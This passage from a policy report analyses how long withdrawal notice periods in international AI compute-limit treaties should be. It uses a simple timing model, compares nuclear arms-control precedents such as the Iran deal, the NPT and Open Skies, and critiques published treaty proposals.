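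Restrictions on research mostly affect how capable the departing state's first model above the limit would be. If nobody improved algorithms for three years, that model would be about as good as one trained with the same computation when the treaty began, without the 27-fold gain that better algorithms would have provided. But if one party observed a research ban and another secretly ignored it, the party that complied would take longer to return to the frontier.

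A state with its hardware in storage may have working data centres by the time its withdrawal takes effect if the treaty lets it rehire engineers, buy chips and reassemble its clusters during the notice period.

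## How to calculate the notice an AI treaty needs

A notice period is long enough if the other parties can finish responding before the departing state has a model above the treaty's limit. Suppose they need nine months to respond, and the state needs four months to restart development and produce such a model. Five months' notice is enough if the treaty bans all preparation before the exit, but the notice must be eight months if the treaty allows three months of preparation. These figures come from a simple mathematical model made for this report.

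### The formula

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Notice period, from the notice to the effective date | To be calculated |
| B | Restart time, from the start of preparations to the first model above the limit | 4 months |
| p | Permitted preparation, the part of B that the state completes lawfully during the notice period | 0 or 3 months |
| R | Response time, which the other parties need to confirm what is happening, decide what to do and make it effective | 9 months |
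| W | Warning time, from the notice to the first model above the limit | To be calculated |

The model assumes that the state starts preparing on the day it gives notice and obeys the treaty until its exit takes effect. Permitted preparation cannot exceed N, because the state has only N months to do it, or B, because B is the total amount of work.

On the effective date the state still has B − p months of work left, so the warning time is

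W = N + B − p

The other parties have enough time if W is at least R, which means that

N ≥ R − B + p

Suppose Ruritania gives notice on 1 March and needs four months of work to get its model ready, and the other parties will be ready on 1 December. If the treaty bans preparation before withdrawal, five months' notice is enough, because Ruritania leaves on 1 August and has the model ready on 1 December. If the treaty lets Ruritania spend three months rehiring engineers and reassembling its clusters before it leaves, only one month of work remains on 1 August, and the model is ready on 1 September. The treaty then needs eight months' notice, so that Ruritania leaves on 1 November and has the model ready on 1 December.

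The next table gives the notice needed, in months, for other restart times when R is nine months. The last column shows an extreme case in which the state is allowed to do everything except the final stretch of training that crosses the limit.

| Restart time (B) | Treaty bans preparation | Treaty allows three months | Treaty allows almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
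| 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The low estimate is 5.5 months for a state that must build data centres and 1.5 months for one whose data centres are intact. As B approaches zero, the notice needed approaches R, so faster AI development calls for longer notice.

Drafters will not know B or p exactly, but they can rely on two limits. Because p cannot exceed B, the warning time is never shorter than N. A notice period equal to R is always long enough for a state that obeys the treaty, however fast it can restart and however much it prepares. Because p also cannot exceed N, the warning time is never shorter than B, so a state whose restart time is at least R gives enough warning even without a notice period.

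Because of the second limit, a six-month notice period adds no time if the treaty allows almost all preparation and the restart takes eight months. The state does six months of the work before it leaves and two months afterwards, so its model is ready after eight months, as it would be with no notice period.

States have often begun preparing before they gave notice. If a state has already done some of the work lawfully, B in the formula should be the time it still needs. For example, if a restart takes four months and the state did two months of work in advance, it has only two months left, so the other parties need seven months' notice instead of five. This is true even if the treaty bans further preparation after notice is given. A notice period equal to R is still enough.

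Restart time is also likely to fall while a treaty is in force. In the closest published model to this one, economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two powers freeze their AI capabilities while their computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. The trailing power is six months behind. If it secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would catch up with the frozen leader in 12 months. If it waited a year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, although the visible gap had not changed.

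These figures describe an illustrative scenario, and catching up with a rival is different from passing a treaty's limit. But if restart time fell in the same way and R stayed at nine months, a treaty that banned preparation would need no notice at first, about 12 days' notice after one year, and three and a quarter months' notice after two years. Within its first year, a treaty that allowed almost all preparation would go from needing no notice to needing nine months' notice.

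The starting figure also depends on how evenly matched the two powers are in computing capacity. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind but with as much capacity as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

### When an outsider is catching up

A party that wants to leave because a state outside the treaty is about to overtake every member will want a short notice period. Finke imagines an outside state that is well behind, then acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building data centers for them.

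Let T be the time from the threatened party's notice until the outsider passes the limit. The threatened party wants its own model by then, so it wants N + B − p to be no more than T. The other parties still want the same quantity to be at least R:

R ≤ N + B − p ≤ T

No notice period can satisfy both sides unless R is no greater than T.

Finke's two construction times, four months and twelve, suggest two values for T. If the outsider then needs three months to train a model, which is an assumption, T is seven or fifteen months. With R at nine months and B at four, the two sides want these notice periods:

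| Outsider passes the limit in | Permitted preparation | Other parties need at least | Threatened party wants at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | None | 5 months | 3 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 15 months | None | 5 months | 11 months |
| 15 months | 3 months | 8 months | 14 months |

When T is fifteen months, the drafters can choose any notice period within a six-month range. When T is seven months, no period meets both demands. With preparation banned, five months' notice would mean that the threatened party passed the limit two months after the outsider, while three months' notice would give the others only seven months to complete a nine-month response. Permitting preparation raises the minimum and maximum notice by the same amount, so they remain two months apart, which is the difference between R and T.

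T depends heavily on which countries have joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. T would therefore start well above nine months in a treaty that includes both countries, and below nine months in one without China.

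T also shrinks if the parties are slow to detect the outsider, because T is counted from the notice, not from the day the outsider starts building. In the fifteen-month case, a delay of more than six months would leave T below R.

If R is greater than T, changing the notice period only decides which side runs short of time. The parties could instead respond faster, keep chips away from the outsider, or release everyone from the limit together. A joint release may suit them all, since an outsider that threatens one member probably threatens the others. They can also shorten the notice period by unanimous consent. A joint release is harder to agree on if the other members don't believe in the threat. Under a supreme-interests clause, the departing state judges the danger for itself, so a state that only wants to get ahead could claim that almost any outsider is a threat.

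### When a state breaks the treaty at once

The formula fails if the departing state does not obey the treaty during its notice period. A state that begins a banned training programme on the day it gives notice has its model after B months, however long the notice period is. If the other states wait for proof of the breach before responding, and detect it after D months, they have only B − D months left. If B is four months and D is one, they have three months to complete a response that takes nine.

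The notice period still has some legal value in this case. Because the training run is a breach, the other parties would not have to argue over their right to act, which could shorten R a little.

Gan's model deals mainly with secret cheating. A power that complies with the agreement stays ahead only if the time taken to detect the cheating and restart its own work is shorter than the cheater's catch-up time. An inspection standard that is adequate on the first day can become too slow as the pause continues. Suppose inspectors aim to find any secret programme within a year, and they find one after ten months. If that programme began a year into the pause, it overtook the leader after 8.61 months, before the inspectors found it, even though they met their standard.

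Monitoring can discourage cheating without being this fast. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable at the start of the pause. A state that cheated anyway would escape timely discovery 68 per cent of the time. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration rather than estimating them from evidence, but the result matters to a drafter because monitoring good enough to deter a calculating government may still give the other parties no warning.

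### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA's inspectors have a similar timing problem, since they must discover a diversion of nuclear material before a state can turn it into a weapon. The agency starts from "conversion time", the time a state needs to turn a given material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. It does not count moving the material or assembling the weapon. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2001 gives these conversion times and the detection goals that go with them:

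| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium or thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Under the IAEA's 2001 rules, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency may allow longer if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 2022 edition has the same conversion times and still uses them to work out how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion.

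The conversion times are based on the pessimistic assumptions that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The equivalent for an AI treaty would be to use a low value of B, on the assumption that the departing state has already cleaned its data, written its code and tested its clusters on smaller models.

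Detection goals are a poor guide to the length of a notice period because they leave little or no time for a response. A state with plutonium metal could turn it into weapon components in ten days, while inspectors working to a one-month goal might not discover that the plutonium was missing for another three weeks. Detection goals also get shorter as the dangerous act becomes faster, but a notice period has to get longer. As restart times fell, an AI treaty would need more frequent inspections to catch cheating and longer notice of lawful exits.

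### The one-year target in the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to leave time for a response. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the outline negotiators agreed on in Lausanne that April, defines "breakout" time as the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. The White House estimated that Iran then needed two to three months and said the deal would extend this to at least a year, for at least ten years.

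The extra time came from limits on equipment and material. Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and to use only 5,060 of them for enrichment. It also agreed to reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. The surplus centrifuges would go into storage under IAEA monitoring. In the model, the deal made B longer. An AI treaty that put chips into monitored storage would also lengthen B, so N could be shorter.

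*Nuclear Negotiations with Iran Reach a Decision Point* (2015), from the think tank Center for American Progress, explains the year as time to find out whether Iran was trying to build a weapon, make the diplomatic, economic and military decisions needed to stop it, and carry them out. These steps also make up R. It is less clear that anyone had added them up to reach twelve months. *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left his job coordinating White House policy on weapons of mass destruction. Samore called a year "more than enough time to destroy the facility". Within about a year, the figure was the Obama administration's official position.

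Whether a year was enough depended on the response. Chin and Lincy argue that new sanctions would need more than a year to take hold, so the one-year target relied on the threat of force. A speaker in *Senate Hearing 113-677* in the U.S. also expected that a year's warning would probably leave only a military option. Richard Nephew, a former American sanctions negotiator who supported the deal, testified that the deal gave presidents time to judge Iran's compliance and decide what to do, including whether to use force. The two sides disagreed about the deal, but neither showed that sanctions alone would work within a year.

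The most detailed breakdown of the response is in Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a reprint of a Washington Post article from March 2015. Daily Alert lists its authors as Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, and Ray Takeyh of the Council on Foreign Relations. They describe three stages before any new sanctions could begin:

- American intelligence agencies check the first signs of a violation, which could take months.
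- The IAEA negotiates with Iran for access and reaches a verdict, which could also take months.
- The Security Council argues over the evidence and the remedy, which takes at least a few months more.

If each stage took three months, sanctions would begin after nine months, leaving only three months of the year to hurt Iran's economy. The three authors were sceptical of the deal and had reason to stress delay. They were also describing hidden violations, whereas a withdrawing state announces that it is leaving. But the Security Council's handling of North Korea in 1993 and 2003 gives little reason to think the last stage would go faster.

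President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018. Iran later expanded its programme, and its breakout time fell below a year. The Arms Control Association (2021) put it at three to four months in December 2020. International Crisis Group later quoted Secretary of State Antony Blinken's estimate of "just a few weeks or less". The pro-deterrence think tank JINSA (2022) judged that a breakout time below two months could make it hard for the United States and its partners to detect a dash for a bomb and respond effectively.

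The one-year breakout time would eventually have shrunk even if everyone had complied. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that it would fall to about ten weeks starting in the deal's thirteenth year, as the deal's limits expired. So if a drafter uses a long restart time to justify a short notice period, the treaty has to keep the restart time long until the treaty ends.

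Breakout time also measures capacity, not intent, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out. The same is true of B. A short restart time makes an exit more dangerous to the other parties, but not more likely.

### Estimating the response time for AI

No government has had to respond to a withdrawal from an AI treaty, so the estimates below, in months, are assumptions. They are based on the nuclear precedents, the restart times for AI developers and the deadlines in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

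| Step | Quick | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm how far the state's preparations have gone | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Consult and decide | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Make the response effective | 1.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Response time (R) | 3 | 9 | 21 |

The draft treaty would make confirmation quick on paper. A party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the maximum in the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host must grant access within 24 hours. These deadlines add up to about a week, and the quick estimate allows another week for the inspection.

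However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. If either gave notice, it could apparently block inspections of its own sites until its exit took effect. The other would then depend on its own intelligence gathering, which the draft treaty allows. The slow estimate of three months assumes that inspectors get no useful access, as happened in North Korea in 1993.

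Consultation could take a month if only a few governments had to agree and had discussed the possibility beforehand. The middle estimate is three months, because the Security Council needed two months in 1993 just to ask North Korea to reconsider. Consultation could also take longer than the high estimate of six months. After Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, the other powers took almost fifteen months to sign a replacement.

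The last step varies most because it depends on what the parties decide to do. The quick figure assumes they restart their own development with intact data centres, and the middle figure assumes a four-month restart like the departing state's. The slow figure assumes they rely on sanctions, which Chin and Lincy think would take more than a year. The draft treaty also authorizes sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort, against parties and non-parties alike. These could take effect within days but are hardly a realistic response to a nuclear-armed power's departure.

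If a restart takes four months and the treaty bans preparation, the three totals require zero, five and seventeen months of notice. If the treaty allows three months of preparation, they require zero, eight and twenty months. Uncertainty about R therefore affects the answer more than the rules on preparation do.

Each month the parties cut from R shortens the notice they need by a month, until the notice reaches zero. One way to cut R is to agree on sanctions in advance. The Lausanne outline provided for American and European sanctions to "snap back into place" if Iran failed to meet its commitments, so that governments would not have to design new ones. Parties to an AI treaty could do the same, and they could consult one another while inspectors were still at work.

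The parties might also decide not to restart. They would presumably have joined the treaty because they thought unrestricted development was dangerous, and a second large programme would add to the danger. In Gan's main example, restarting is worth the risk. But when Gan uses the scenario's own figures, in which a race between the two powers has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, even after catching the other side cheating. Restarting becomes worthwhile only after about six months of safety research during the pause. A threat to restart may therefore do little to discourage an early exit.

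### If the response is to leave as well

The quick and middle estimates assume that the other parties are allowed to restart as soon as they decide to. Under most existing treaties, they would first have to give their own notice and wait for it to run out.

Suppose the rival gives notice *k* months after the first state and has the same restart time and permitted preparation. The two states then pass the limit at these times, counted from the first notice:

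- first state: N + B − p
- rival: k + N + B − p

The rival passes the limit *k* months after the first state, whatever the value of N, because it must wait out the notice period too. Suppose the rival takes three months to decide to withdraw (*k* = 3), each state needs four months to pass the limit (B = 4), and the treaty bans preparation during the notice period. With five months' notice, the first state passes the limit in month 9 and the rival in month 12. With two years' notice, they pass it in months 28 and 31. Longer notice delays both states equally, so it doesn't change which one passes the limit first.

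The result is different if the treaty releases every party on the first state's effective date, as the Washington Naval Treaty did. The rival then needs only enough time to make its decision and complete the same permitted preparation before that date, so

N ≥ k + p

If the rival needs three months to decide and three months to prepare, six months' notice lets both states pass the limit at the same time. If the rival took longer to restart than the first state, it would still finish later by the difference, unless it could do the extra work during the notice period.

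## Notice periods proposed for AI agreements

Two published proposals for a compute limit include a notice period. Finke recommends four months, and Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets six. Both are shorter than the middle estimate of response time, which is nine months, and only Finke gives a reason for the figure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty but do not mention withdrawal. The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) requires at least three months' notice, but it does not limit frontier development.

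| Text | What it would restrict | Term | Grounds for leaving | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finke | Training above a compute limit | 5 years, with a possible 2 more | Extraordinary events | 4 months |
| Miotti | Models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and human-level AI of any size | None | Supreme-interests clause, with a statement | 6 months |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Models that public auditors judge too risky | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
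| Council of Europe | Uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law | None | None | 3 to 4 months |

This comparison does not cover every proposal, and others may set different periods. Most writers on AI treaties have concentrated on what to restrict. The review by Scholefield and colleagues covers thresholds, audits, verification and incentives, but has no section on withdrawal. Finke notes that some people see the lack of agreement on how such a treaty would end as an obstacle to having one.

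### The case for four months

Finke assumes that the NATO states and China have accepted a compute limit, but a few weaker AI powers have not. Finke also assumes that no member can switch off another's data centres, although under some proposals members would hold keys to one another's AI hardware. Members therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and Finke thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably join.

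The agreement would last five years. In that time the parties would set up an organization to propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A single party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

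Finke judges each method of relaxing or ending the agreement by four criteria. In order of importance, they are accuracy (whether the method tracks the real danger from AI), preservation of sovereignty, verifiability, and precedent. Withdrawal for extraordinary events scores high on sovereignty but low on accuracy and verifiability. One state's departure is weak evidence of whether AI has become safe, so the purpose of allowing withdrawal is to make states willing to join and less inclined to cheat.

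The argument for the length of the notice period runs as follows:

1. A state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. This puts it roughly level with the leading members.
2. The members should have at least enough time to stay ahead of it.
3. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take twelve.
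4. A member that gives notice when construction starts should therefore be free to exceed the limit four months later.

The recommendation depends on the last step, which is implicit. Finke adds that four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's study. That makes it short but not extreme, though the paper ranks precedent last among its criteria.

### Who gains from four months

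Four months is the maximum notice period under this argument, because a threatened member could not safely wait longer. The four steps do not set a minimum. If the only aim is to keep members ahead of an outsider, one month would be better than four, and no notice would be better still. A minimum has to be based on the other parties' response time, which is not part of the argument.

The maximum is incomplete too, because it leaves out the outsider's training run and the departing member's own restart. If the build and the notice period each take four months, the member finishes first only if its remaining work takes less time than the outsider's training run.

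Suppose the outsider trains for three months and so has its model seven months after the notice. The next table shows when the departing member would have its own model, using the low estimates of restart time.

| Member's starting position | Restart time | Model ready if the treaty bans preparation | Model ready if it allows three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres intact | 1.5 months | Month 5.5 | Month 4 |
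| Chips in storage | 3.5 months | Month 7.5 | Month 4.5 |
| Building anew | 5.5 months | Month 9.5 | Month 6.5 |

Four months' notice is short enough for a member with intact data centres. A member with its chips in storage would finish two weeks after the outsider if the treaty banned preparation, but well before the outsider if the treaty allowed three months of preparation.

The same dates show how much warning the other parties get if the member is really leaving to get ahead of them. The middle estimate is that they need nine months to respond, and only a state that must build anew and is not allowed to prepare gives them that long. A state that has intact data centres and is allowed to prepare gives them four months, which is enough only if they respond almost as fast as the quick estimate of three months.

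The choice of four months over twelve also needs more support. Four months is a record build time, which a state previously far behind would be unlikely to match. If the outsider needed twelve months to build, the same reasoning would allow twelve months' notice. Training at the limit would also only bring the outsider level with members, who may do the same without leaving the treaty. To overtake them, it would have to exceed the limit, although with a working site this might take only a few more weeks.

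Finke cautions that the figure assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing capacity. If they could track chips worldwide, they might learn of the threat before construction began, and a threatened member could give notice earlier and accept a longer wait. Finke adds that the figure also assumes constant building times, which could fall if the smallest data centre that the agreement restricts became easier to build.

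The second caveat reveals a conflict between the threatened member's needs and everyone else's. If building took two months instead of four, this method would cut the notice period to two months. But members could probably build faster too, and because restarts would be faster, everyone except the threatened member would need longer notice.

A better reason for short notice is that states might respect it. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom, especially when nobody can halt its data centres. If a state obeys a four-month notice period, the others get at least four months' warning. If a state with intact data centres ignored a twelve-month period and started training at once, the others might get only six weeks. This is a serious argument against a very long notice period, but it does not show that four months is the right length,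 and nobody knows how long a worried government would hold back. Concern for its reputation may not restrain a state that expects a decisive lead. Reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI keep trading with each other, which the paper calls uncertain.

The five-year term also lets a party escape its obligations without giving notice. The agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue it, so a party could apparently wait until the last day and then refuse. This would free every party at once, as the end of the Washington Naval Treaty did. But a party that had planned to refuse could have spent months preparing while the others expected an extension.

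### Six months with few limits on preparation

The 2023 draft, which Miotti wrote with Akash Wasil, has the same 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later treaty. Models between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but regulated. The parties would review the ceiling at least once a year and expect to lower it as algorithms improved. The draft is now mainly of historical interest, although Miotti, as head of the campaign group ControlAI, renewed the call for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

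Under Article XIII, a party that invokes the supreme-interests clause sends its notice to the UN Secretary-General, and its withdrawal takes effect six months after the notice arrives. The wording is borrowed closely from the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the draft doubles the notice period and does not require the departing state to notify the Security Council or the other parties directly, and Miotti does not explain either change.

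The draft bans developing or possessing models above the ceiling, but not the chips and data centres needed to train them. Parties only have to report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips. A departing state could do almost all its preparation lawfully during the six-month notice period, so the other parties could count on little more than six months' warning. That is about three months less than they would need in the middle estimate.

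Even so, six months' notice works better than four in the scenario where an outsider is catching up. A threatened member that could prepare freely might have its model ready almost as soon as its withdrawal took effect in month 6, and the outsider would have its own in month 7. The threatened member would still finish first, and the other parties would get two more months' warning. Such a member could accept any notice period up to seven months.

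Other provisions of the draft affect how quickly the remaining parties could respond. A hotline between national leaders might speed up consultation. Each party must also test emergency plans for halting a dangerous training run, though these would do little to stop a run in another country. The draft leaves the inspection protocol and the enforcement agency to later negotiations, so a state could give notice before any inspectors existed to confirm what it was doing.

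The treaty would enter into force after only two ratifications. If the United States and China were not among the early members, a party could cite their AI programmes as an extraordinary event almost from the first day.

### Leaving out the exit clause

Finke recommends a four-month notice period for the case where a state outside the treaty has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, which Finke considers pessimistic. If every capable state joins, as Finke thinks likely, the treaty would have no withdrawal clause and therefore no notice period.

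Finke supports this view with the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The naval treaty had an exit clause, which Japan used, so it is an odd precedent for leaving one out. The paper also places Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it less than thirteen years after signing. The treaty is better evidence for binding states for a fixed number of years, since no state could leave before the end of 1936. A five-year agreement without an exit clause would bind states in much the same way.

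An outsider could still emerge during those five years, and a threatened member would then have only the default exits in the Vienna Convention. The warning about states with too little freedom applies most strongly here, because a member with no clear lawful exit has more reason to break the agreement.

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is a list of provisions with no exit terms, probably because they left the final clauses to negotiators. If states signed it without an exit clause, a state with an implied right to leave would have to give at least twelve months' notice, the Vienna Convention's default, which is twice the longest period in the other proposals.

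This treaty would need long notice in any case. Government AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold during development, and states would have to pause any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers could continue work on models that passed, so their largest data centres would stay in use and their teams would stay practised. A state that withdrew would only have to resume work on a paused model, so the state's restart time could be close to zero. The notice needed would then be close to the full nine months.

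By comparison, a treaty that kept chips in storage and banned preparation would need 5.5 months' notice, using the low estimate of restart time. So the treaty that restricts development less needs the longer notice period. It also gives states less reason to leave, because they can keep building large models as long as the auditors are satisfied.

### The Council of Europe's three months

A party may leave the Council of Europe's convention at any time and without giving a reason. Under Article 35, three months must pass after the Secretary General receives the notice, and the exit takes effect on the first day of the following month. A notice received on either 10 or 31 January would therefore take effect on 1 May. The convention uses the same three-month formula for its own entry into force, later accessions and extensions to new territories. This suggests that the period is standard wording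 rather than an estimate of how long the other parties would need to respond.

The length of the convention's notice period hardly matters for frontier AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A party could therefore train the largest model in the world without giving notice of withdrawal or breaching the convention, as long as its testing did not threaten anyone's rights.

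Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the United States but not China as a signatory, so the convention's three-month notice period does not show what the two leading AI powers would accept from each other. Negotiators might still copy it, because the convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and Peacock and colleagues found that states favour notice periods they have signed before.

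## How to draft the clause so that the wait gives protection

A nine-month notice period can give almost no protection if the departing state can count time from an earlier notice, shut out inspectors or assemble its chips while it waits. Drafters can close most of these gaps in the exit clause, but no wording will constrain a state that has decided to ignore the treaty.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the strictest exit terms of the proposals for a compute limit. It requires twelve months' notice, compared with four in Finke's proposal and six in Miotti's, and the departing state must give up its AI hardware during that time.

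### When the clock starts

In 2003 North Korea claimed that it owed only one more day of notice because it had served the rest ten years earlier. The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) proposed a reading of the NPT that would rule this out. A departing state would have to send a diplomatic note to every party and to the president of the Security Council. The three months would run from the date it sent the note, and no other declaration, public statement or letter of intention could shorten the period. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, repeated the rule in *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a working paper for an NPT review conference. Because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have already endorsed the principle, it should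 be one of the easier parts of an AI clause to negotiate.

Neither paper expressly covers a state that revokes its notice and later gives notice again, but the United States' notices to the World Health Organization (WHO) offer a precedent. The United States gave notice of leaving in July 2020 and retracted it on 20 January 2021, more than six months into a one-year wait, according to the United Nations' *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (2021). It gave notice again on 22 January 2025, and the United Nations' 2025 notification set the effective date a full year later, without counting the time that had passed under the first notice. The precedent is weak because the one-year rule comes from a condition that Congress attached when the United States joined.

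Crediting the time a state has already waited under a revoked notice might make it more willing to revoke. Without credit, a state that revokes its notice in return for a promise would have to start waiting again if the promise were broken. But credit is easy to abuse. Under a nine-month period, a state could give notice, revoke it after eight months and then be able to leave on one month's notice for years.

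Drafters must also decide what makes a notice valid. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022), a paper by twelve states including Japan and Germany, would treat an NPT notice as invalid unless it met every requirement, including a concrete explanation of the extraordinary events. This puts pressure on a state with weak reasons, but somebody has to judge whether the explanation is good enough. If nobody clearly has that job, it may be unclear whether a state has left, as with the American withdrawal from the WHO. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) announced that the exit was complete on 22 January 2026, while the WHO describes the American notice as still awaiting consideration by its governing bodies. Under a compute limit, a dispute like this would leave other governments unsure whether a training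 run was lawful.

A mechanical test is safer. A secretariat could check within a few days whether each required item was present, without judging the reasons. The most useful item would be a list of the state's chips, computing clusters and stored models, which inspectors could compare with what they found.

### What the departing state may do while it waits

The European Union wanted NPT members to affirm that preparing to withdraw in order to build nuclear weapons violates the treaty's objectives. Such a rule depends on proving a government's purpose. That would be very hard in AI, because engineers who clean data for a small, lawful model do the same work they would do for a large one.

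Scher and colleagues would instead require the departing state, under international supervision, to remove its chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They acknowledge that these terms go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties.

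A state that obeyed these exit terms might be unable to restart at all, but it would also have little reason to leave. A party threatened by an outsider would have to disarm itself to respond. This conflicts with Finke's warning that states with too little freedom are more likely to break an agreement. Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that do not depend on the departing state's cooperation, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several parties renew their licences. Governments may be reluctant to give a rival this power, since the rival could use it in an unrelated crisis.

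A standstill requires less of the departing state, which keeps its hardware but must leave it where it is. The rules mainly cover preparations that inspectors can see.

| Preparation | How inspectors could check | Rule during the notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking chips out of storage | Seals, cameras and counts | Ban |
| Building or enlarging clusters | Satellite images and site visits | Ban |
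| Installing faster links between chips | Inspection of the cabling | Ban |
| Buying more chips | Exporters' records | Ban |
| Medium-sized training runs | Monitoring at the data centre | Ban on runs that normally need approval |
| Hiring engineers, writing code, cleaning data | Interviews and employment records | Reporting only |

The cabling matters because, with 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than answering users' questions does. A data centre with slow links between its chips can therefore serve users but cannot easily train a large model.

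If a state's chips are in storage, a standstill would leave all 3.5 months of the fastest restart until after the exit, instead of 1.5 months. A standstill does much less against a state whose clusters are already running, because that state has almost nothing to assemble. A longer notice period gives better protection against such a state.

Drafters also need a penalty for breaking the standstill. One option is to pause the notice period until inspectors confirm that the withdrawing state has corrected the breach. This requires no sanctions or vote. But hostile inspectors could keep the state in the treaty indefinitely, or the state might lose patience and leave on the original date.

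### Inspections and an early meeting

North Korea refused to offer inspections during its 1993 notice period, as Bunn and Timerbaev describe, which left other governments guessing. The 2015 working paper for the NPT Review Conference calls for an early meeting of the IAEA's board and a final inventory of the departing state's nuclear items. The inventory is urgent because inspectors may lose access when the withdrawal takes effect.

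An AI treaty should remove a state's power to obstruct inspections once that state gives notice of withdrawal. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require unanimity for each short-notice inspection, limit these inspections to 20 a year in any one country, and let the host approve the inspectors. These safeguards protect commercial and military secrets while everyone is a member in good standing, but after a notice they would let the departing state control what the others could learn. The drawback of removing them is that a government will be reluctant to admit inspectors from states that may soon be its open rivals.

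The Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, offers a model for requiring an early meeting. The governments that keep its official papers must convene all the parties between 30 and 60 days after a withdrawal notice, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*. The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020, and all 34 parties met by video on 6 July, according to the OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty discusses U.S. intent* (2020). They discussed how the treaty would work without the United States, including flight quotas and finances.

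The meeting did not change American policy. *U.S. Withdrawal Raises Open Skies Questions* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister as saying that many participants treated the exit as "something foregone". Russia gave its own notice in June 2021, and the parties met again about a month later, according to the OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The rule produced a prompt meeting both times, which is more than the NPT guarantees. The nuclear ban treaty is weaker because an extraordinary meeting needs the support of a third of its parties, according to the text published by the United Nations. To achieve more than Open Skies did, an AI treaty should give the meeting something to decide, such as which sanctions would apply.

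#### Goldschmidt's proposals for the NPT

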